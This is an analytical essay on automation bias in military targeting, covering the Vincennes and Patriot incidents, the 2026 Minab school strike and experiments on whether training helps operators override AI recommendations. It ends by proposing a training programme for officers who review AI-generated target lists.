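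The crew had formed an expectation and fitted the evidence to it. One operator picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, and reported a possible F-14 fighter. Another looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. An officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged this, but the crew did not resolve the doubt. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Navy investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

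The crew of the Vincennes gave a correct Aegis reading less weight than a mistaken belief. This was a more serious failure than deferring too much to a computer, which popular accounts sometimes blame. The ship had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", but it did so under its own procedures for flights leaving Iran. Discounting the reading had an effect similar to algorithm aversion, but Aegis had not advised the crew to hold fire, and nobody had decided to distrust it.

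Better-trained operators might have re-read the altitude aloud or insisted on an answer to the officer's suggestion, but the equipment was also part of the problem. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to read numbers from a small screen and work out whether they were rising. Later analysts also suggested that the system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. If so, the captain could have asked about the airliner by its old number and received accurate information about the other aircraft.

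### The Patriots: the crews believed a wrong classification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which use radar and missiles to defend against air attack, wrongly identified two friendly jets as threats, and the operators believed them. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

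The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew believed it was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

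The Patriot system had misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Automation and trust made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy launched only a handful of ballistic missiles. The batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

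Training contributed to the Patriot deaths because the crews did roughly what their instructors had taught them. Practice with false alarms could have made them doubt the classification, but a crew that hesitated over a real missile could have died. The broad criteria and missing communications were beyond the crews' control.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, its military investigators reached a preliminary finding that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school because of a targeting mistake, according to a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in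 Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

The accounts agree that the central error was labeling the building a military target when the US Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, the intended target, but satellite images showed that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. It later had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Officers are supposed to check old data against newer imagery, but they either did not do so or did not catch the mistake.

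In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database did contain warnings that some intelligence was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these for "expediency", according to anonymous sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. If these sources are right, commanders overrode a problem that the software had flagged.

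### What part did AI play?

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The base would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff choose in advance and keep on a list that military lawyers can review. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the disaster, because an internet search would have found the school.

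Bloomberg's later investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, gives AI a larger role. EconoTimes' summary, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), reports that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Another summary, Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), reports that some staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. That would be an error of omission, because they would have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the software had checked the intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

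These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the false label before the war, and Maven could have passed it on in a new list that looked freshly checked. It is unclear whether reviewers would have caught the mistake without Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used old maps and misidentified it as an arms agency's headquarters. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Such errors can happen without AI, but Maven may still have made the one in Minab more likely by producing more targets than people could check.

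David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary, but a person could have made the final decision under every account of what went wrong.

### Where the investigation stands

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In May, its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official replied that the independent investigation had replaced that review and that the delay reflected failures going back years. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not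 released the findings.

A United Nations fact-finding mission published its own report in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). It also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible. American officials did not meet the mission, so it could not examine how they had used Maven.

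### Which failures could an operator have caught?

The table sorts the reported failures in Minab by who could have corrected them. It is provisional because most of the details come from anonymous sources.

| Reported failure | Kind of failure | Could a better-trained reviewer have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The target database listed the school as a naval facility | Data | Only by consulting something else |
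| The 2019 note was in an unconnected system | Data | No, unless the reviewer knew to search there |
| Reviewers did not notice the fence, entrances and sports field | Verification | Probably, with recent images and enough time |
| Some staff expected Maven to find stale data | Reliance on the system | Yes, if somebody had explained what Maven did not check |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Command | A reviewer could have objected, but not stopped the strike |
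| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Staffing | No |

The last failure followed deep staff cuts. Central Command's civilian-harm staff reportedly fell from more than ten to one, and a centre that Congress set up to support such teams shrank from over 30 people to seven, according to Rep. Crow's office (2026). Even if an officer like Holt had learned to ask for a specialist's opinion, almost nobody was left to give one.

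Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up this kind of error. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. Investigators in the Minab case interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

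## Does training make people better at overriding AI?

Some of the staff who reviewed targets for the war against Iran reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence by itself. A lesson on what the software does not check might have corrected that belief. But a lesson can also teach people to distrust a system when it is right, so a fair test of training has to count both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Most such tests have used students or doctors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

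### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 the researchers invited the 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point to take an online test, and 236 completed it for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each, in which the pictures hid some of the aircraft's features.

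After most answers, a "team member" offered a second opinion. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it.

The comparison group came from an earlier survey, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same test to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, compared with 14% for the cadets.

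The table shows results for the easier rounds in which the advice came from the algorithm. It leaves out the harder rounds because a feature was completely hidden in them, so nobody could check the advice against the guide.

| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
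| Model's estimate of the share misled when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The statistical model covers only rounds with wrong advice, so its estimates are about twice as high. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The model's estimates better measure how often wrong advice misleads people, but on either measure the cadets were misled less than half as often.

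Even the larger figures probably understate the cadets' advantage. People who had already chosen the wrong answer agreed with the wrong advice from the start, so they could not switch to it. This must have happened more often among the public, who were worse at the task.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative, because they seem to count everyone who left an answer unchanged, including people whose answer already matched the advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so correct advice would usually have confirmed the answer they had just given. If half of their 516 rounds had right advice, the 229 recorded rejections would cover nearly nine in ten of the correct recommendations, but perhaps 200 of those rejections were really agreement.

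So the similar rates of 44% and 45% don't show that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public. The data also don't support Kahn and colleagues' finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

This gap makes the cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice harder to interpret. The advice was no more accurate than chance, so anyone who could use the guide did best by ignoring it. A stubborn cadet who never changed an answer would have made no automation-bias errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure both whether people catch an AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. The published West Point counts show only whether cadets caught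 errors.

However, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-founded trust. Trusting tested systems more is sensible in general, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer with the same habit would depend on the honesty of whoever certified the system.

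### Did their training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less easily misled, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with AI. But the study did not randomly assign people to attend West Point, and the cadets differed from the public group in many ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public group, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public group.

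The cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice. The public group got 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of them may have misunderstood the task or not tried hard, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly, and the model doesn't account for effort.

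Once the model controlled for West Point attendance, people with more background in AI were not misled less often. This is only mild evidence against the idea that lessons about AI explain the result, because the index of AI background covers things like having used a translation app or heard about AI in the news, and may miss what cadets learn in class.

Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI changed little in that time. But their comparison group consisted of young people with university experience, and many people like them had used chatbots by 2025 and seen them make mistakes. Surveying civilian students in the same month as the cadets would have removed this doubt. Comparing first-year with final-year cadets, as Bell did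 in his surveys on sparing civilians, would have shown whether the difference grew at West Point.

Checking the advice was also easier than it would be in real targeting. Cadets had a guide that let them do it in seconds, while Captain Holt would have needed 40 minutes and a source outside her screen. The cadets' mistakes also put no lives at risk. The experiment tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they miss something the software fails to flag, because cadets could correct an answer only after an adviser had spoken up.

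### Can a little knowledge of AI make things worse?

The full survey of 9,000 adults is a reason for caution about short introductions to AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, programming experience and use of AI products, then estimated how often people changed their answers after advice from the algorithm. The rate was 20% among people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

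Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to question it. If so, a one-hour briefing might make a wary officer overconfident.

The survey offers only indirect evidence that training helps, because it compared different people rather than following anyone as they learned. Few respondents were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from respondents who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes that affected whether an answer was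 right corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background.

Overconfidence can also lead people to rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted. An instructor would need to know which problem a class has, because a warning about AI errors could help people who trust the system too much but harm those who trust themselves too much.

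### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the best-known trial of people with formal AI training. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In mid-2025 each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive the original recommendations and the other half to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

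Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors offered accurate recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three cases with flawed recommendations produced the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Doctors could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did.

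The trial's conclusion is that even AI-trained doctors are vulnerable to automation bias. A sceptic could answer that it shows only that people do worse with bad information than with good. Doctors would also score lower after reading a textbook with errors in it, and that wouldn't show a bias towards textbooks. Since every doctor had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the flawed recommendations pulled doctors below their unaided level or failed to lift them above it. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 25.

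Experiments that include people working without AI partly answer the sceptic. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, participants who saw wrong AI suggestions made wrong decisions significantly more often than participants who saw none, so wrong suggestions were worse than no suggestions. Experienced tutors gave in to wrong suggestions less often than lay participants in most formats, though the two groups did about equally well without AI.

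Work experience seems to protect people more than the AI course did, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. For someone in Holt's job, this suggests that skill at reading satellite images may be a better defence than a course about AI. However, doctors who stay in radiology for decades may have been better at it from the start.

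In a newer study, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Every student heard the lecture, so the lecture's effect is unknown here too.

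### Letting trainees see the system fail

The Patriot crews' training in 2003 included little practice with failures. Experiments suggest that such practice works, within narrow limits. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it did fail during training, giving no alarm for two of ten faults.

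In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the warned group's failure rate fell to 22%, close to the other group's 18%, since by then they had also seen it fail. The groups were small, and the first comparison was about 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

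The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, about equally in both groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults had learned to watch for missed faults, but not to doubt its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found that students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no more monitoring while the aid was quiet.

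Training for targeting staff would therefore have to include each kind of failure separately, such as an outdated entry, a building the software did not flag and a misleadingly high score. One in five of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to disprove it, so they needed practice in acting on what they had found rather than in checking.

Explaining the errors in advance can also help. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students, alone or in pairs, did a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's 1999 study. The aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group also learned about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them.

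Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told they could check and 3.31 among those told they must. Compared with telling students they could check, explaining the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, while ordering them to check made no significant difference. Explaining the errors had no effect on how many unannounced events students missed. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, which is a reason not to rely on a second reviewer like Holt's commander.

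Both experiments show that specific training can reduce specific errors, at least for a few hours. In both, the test came straight after the training. But even the students who had learned about the errors followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is right if preventing it means eliminating it.

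### Making people answer for their decisions

In the 1990s, NASA researchers tested whether students and airline pilots would check decisions more carefully if they expected to justify them. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*).

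An organisation may not be able to create this feeling of accountability. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that deliberately making some pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and check their instruments whatever anyone tells them.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later, more encouraging experiment, in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when the researchers held them accountable. The contrast with the pilots could mean that accountability helps novices who would otherwise make little effort but adds little for professionals who already take their work seriously. Targeting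 officers are more like the pilots than the students, so accountability may add little for them too.

### Warnings on the screen

Changing what people see on the screen may work better than training them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 72 doctors into two groups. Every doctor saw six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other AI models.

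The doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Unlike the West Point counts, the score includes cases where the advice was right as well as cases where it was wrong, so doctors could not have raised it by distrusting all the advice.

These doctors had AI training too, at least ten hours according to Decentrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration. The cues still helped them, so courses of that length had left room for improvement.

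The coloured light gave doctors a second opinion on each recommendation as well as a reminder to be careful, so doctors who simply obeyed it would have improved as long as the three models were usually right. Such a light works only if the checking models make different mistakes from the system they check. In Holt's case, three models reading the same six-year-old database entry would all have rated the flour warehouse a sound target, and the light would have been green, giving an operator who trusted it even less reason to look further.

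Cues that carry no information about the case have worked less well. In Skitka's experiment, half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. Those prompted about the plan's assumptions made the most accurate judgments, while those given "what if" prompts did worse than those given no prompt.

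Showing people the AI's explanations does not reliably help either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best kind of support varied with the task. Participants who saw the AI's explanations overrode its errors least often in one task, though that difference could be chance, and most often in another. An army would have to test each display with its own operators on their own task.

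The effort needed to correct a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Training might change people's view of AI, but the effort required depends on the software and on headquarters' procedures.

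### None of this was ethics training

The doctors learned about language models, and the students in the simulators learned how an automated aid can fail. None of these experiments tested whether teaching the law of war or military values makes anyone better at overriding a machine. The West Point cadets had received a great deal of ethics education, the kind that Bell linked to a greater willingness to accept risk for civilians, but the comparison can't separate the effects of that education from those of everything else West Point provides.

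It is therefore unknown whether caring more about civilians makes an operator check more. It might, since the pilots who felt accountable of their own accord verified more, and ethics education aims to build commitments that people hold as their own. But the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis after looking at all the evidence against it did not lack motivation, and an ethics course would not have told Holt what the warehouse's score was based on.

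Ethics training might also change which errors people make without reducing the total. A reviewer who has learned to put civilians first may reject more recommended strikes, including lawful ones. Researchers would record rejecting a lawful strike as algorithm aversion, just as they would record ignoring a correct warning that a building is a clinic, even though the second mistake could kill the people inside. Kahn and colleagues likewise pooled cases in which the algorithm wrongly called an aircraft friendly with cases in which it wrongly called one an enemy. A study of ethics training would have to separate the two kinds of error, because a soldier who has learned restraint should be hardest to mislead when the algorithm's mistake would kill someone.

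## How should operators be prepared to supervise and override AI targeting?

Armed forces already have staff approve targets that software recommends, without waiting for a study that separates these kinds of error. Governments have promised to train those staff, though some of the promises are firmer than others.

### What the rules ask for

The commitment most relevant to Captain Holt's job is in the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The governments that endorsed it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand what a system can and cannot do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration covers military AI generally, including software that only recommends targets. But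 it is not legally binding, and each government decides what to teach and whether to check that the training worked.

U.S. weapon operators come under a firmer rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The military services must certify that operators have learned enough about a system's capabilities and tactics to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to fool it. Before the department fields certain new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the training has been shown to work. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need this check, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases. The directive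 does not mention automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also points out that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition.

The directive may not cover Holt. It governs weapon systems, and a program that ranks buildings for a person to approve may not count as one. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the department extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, calls that a "big change".

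On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement. The department does not appear to have replaced the 2023 text since then.

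The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced similar language. Under the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, states would give operators and their chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" and act to prevent automation bias "as much as possible". A newer draft followed in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls two of its requirements essential: human judgement and control over the weapons, and testing in realistic and variable conditions. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's references to preventing bias, which can mean skewed data as well as automation bias. The experts' chair told a United Nations (2026) meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's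 *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. These talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person's intervention, so even a strong treaty might not cover someone who approves a list of targets.

### What forces teach now

Public documents contain more about general education than about training for particular systems. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its academic theme for 2024–25 was leadership and machines on the battlefield. US Army chaplains, who counsel operators but do not check targets, met in Europe in September 2026 and discussed the dissociation that soldiers can feel while flying drones through a video headset, Campbell reports.

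There seems to be no public syllabus, number of training hours or pass mark for officers who review an AI system's target list. Armed forces may well teach more than they publish, since a lesson on a system's blind spots would be useful to an enemy. But if some of Maven's users expected it to detect outdated intelligence, either nobody had taught them otherwise or the training had not worked.

### Before the first live list

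A better programme can draw on the experiments with students, pilots, police officers and cadets. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some of its parts are much better supported by evidence than others.

Operators should first learn how their own system fails. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because in Skitka's randomised experiment, students who had learned about specific kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid. But the lesson did not help them notice faults that the aid failed to announce.

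The list of failures for Holt's software could be short. The program does not check how old a record is. Its score measures resemblance to earlier targets and rises if an old record lists the building as military. A clinic that nobody entered in the database will not appear on the screen. Each item should include a real example and, if measured, a failure rate. The people who maintain the software and the database have to supply these facts and revise them after every update. Commanders need to learn the list too.

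Operators should also practise judging a site before they see what the software recommends. Someone who has already written down "looks commercial" will notice if the software's recommendation differs. The evidence for this is thin. Both the West Point cadets and the public group they were compared with answered before receiving advice, so that experiment can't show whether answering first helps. Some of the medical students who ranked diagnoses before consulting a chatbot still ended up less accurate. People who commit early may also cling to a wrong answer when the software is right.

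If an army adopts this method, the display should hide the database label as well as the score, because a label such as "rocket store" above a photograph of lorries already reveals the recommendation to the officer. In the flour warehouse case, and by most accounts in Minab, the error was in the label.

Practice on planted errors has the best support of anything in the programme. The engineering students who had seen their aid miss faults were far more likely to catch the next missed fault than those who had only heard a warning. Because that practice did not help them spot wrong diagnoses, instructors should plant every kind of failure on the system's list of known failures. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators of more reliable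 systems therefore need more practice with failures in training.

Most of the AI's recommendations in an exercise should be right, because crews who expect an error every time will learn to refuse everything. Instructors should plant errors only in a training copy of the system, since a false target that got into a live target list could lead to a strike.

Some sessions should use the time limits of a real operation and come at the end of a long shift. The case for this is weaker than for planted errors. The Norwegian cadets foresaw fewer moral problems when tired, but that does not show that rehearsing while exhausted helps. Even if it doesn't, the sessions would show commanders how many errors crews catch under these conditions. If good crews catch hardly any with three minutes per site, a three-minute review is worth very little.

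### Refusing to approve

An officer can find an error and still give in when a superior wants the target list, much as some of the Norwegian cadets at the dimly lit camp noticed something odd and fired anyway. Operators should therefore rehearse refusing a superior in front of colleagues and under time pressure.

The rehearsal should separate two kinds of refusal. An officer who believes a strike would be a crime must refuse an order to take part in it. Far more often, she will not know whether the target is military, and she must then refuse to record a check she has not made. "I can't clear this one, because everything in the file goes back to one old entry" is easier to say than "this order is unlawful", and a commander can respond by finding another source.

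The evidence for this part is indirect. The Norwegian seawater experiment suggests that a single objection can make it easier for others to hold back, and the Dutch defence survey linked confidence to the intention to speak up, but neither tested rehearsal. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether rehearsing refusals helps targeting staff reject wrong recommendations in particular, or just makes them reject more recommendations overall.

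The operator's own commander then has to tell her what he expects. The evidence that this should come from him is suggestive at best, because the studies of the Iraq course and the police supervisors' conversations did not isolate the effect of who was speaking. A speech about responsibility is unlikely to be enough, since making airline pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. It would be more useful for the commander to say that he would rather receive 150 checked targets than 200 unchecked ones, that an officer may defer a site without a lengthy written justification, and that he will not rank officers by how many targets they approve. He should say this before the exercise, then respond well when an officer refuses a target in front of the others.

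### After the decision

An operator who stops one wrong recommendation protects one building, but if she also reports it, somebody can look for the same mistake elsewhere. She needs to know where to send the report, how sure she has to be, and who must answer it. In the Minab case, the analyst's note never reached the target database, so a course on reporting would not have helped her.

Evidence that teaching increases actual reports is very weak, because the Iraq evaluation measured only what soldiers said they would do. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The near misses would be most useful to instructors, who could turn them into the next set of planted errors.

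Finally, crews should talk through difficult cases, including ones they handled correctly. The debriefings in Chicago's police course are a good model, but they were only one part of the course, so the trial can't show what they contributed. The Swiss week of case discussion had some lasting benefit, but only on written dilemmas. These discussions might also help someone live with a wrong strike, though no trial has shown that they prevent moral injury.

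Crews can learn only from cases whose outcomes they know, so units would have to pass assessments of a strike back to the people who approved it. Headquarters often treat these assessments as a matter for a few senior officers.

### The flour warehouse again

Suppose Holt took this programme two months before the war. On the second night the warehouse reaches her queue. The screen first shows recent images without a label, and she notes lorries at the loading doors, small vans at the front and no guards. She writes "probably commercial, not sure" before the screen shows the record and its score of 94.

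She remembers from the exercises that the score relies on the database entry. The entry is six years old, and she finds no other source for the claim about rockets. Checking takes four minutes, one more than her average allows. A major tells her that the list closes in twenty minutes and that the site has a high score. She answers that the score and the record are the same piece of evidence, and that she will defer the site unless somebody has something newer. The major doesn't like it. But the commander has told both of them that officers may defer, so the site moves to another list. An analyst spends 40 minutes on it the next morning and finds the flour merchant in a business directory.

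Holt reports the entry. The owner of the database corrects it and searches for other entries that the same office recorded that year and nobody has reviewed since. There are eleven, and two are for buildings that are now civilian.

At the end of the week the crew discusses another site that Holt deferred. This one was a rocket store, and the enemy fired from it the next day. The crew doesn't conclude that she was wrong, because she had the same grounds for doubt in both cases. But they work out that one recent image of the access road, which another section had, would have let her tell the two sites apart.

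Little of this would have happened if the vans had not been in the images, or if the commander had wanted 200 approvals by dawn.

### What training cannot supply

No course would let Holt check 200 sites properly in one shift. A headquarters could reduce the load by sorting the list. If 30 of the 200 records were more than two years old, giving those the full 40-minute check and the others three minutes each would take 1,710 minutes, or about three officers' shifts. This would catch the warehouse but miss any error in a recent record.

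The trend is toward smaller targeting teams, because commanders value AI systems partly for the staff they save. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Some of those 2,000 did clerical work that software does better, but others could presumably ask where a piece of information had come from.

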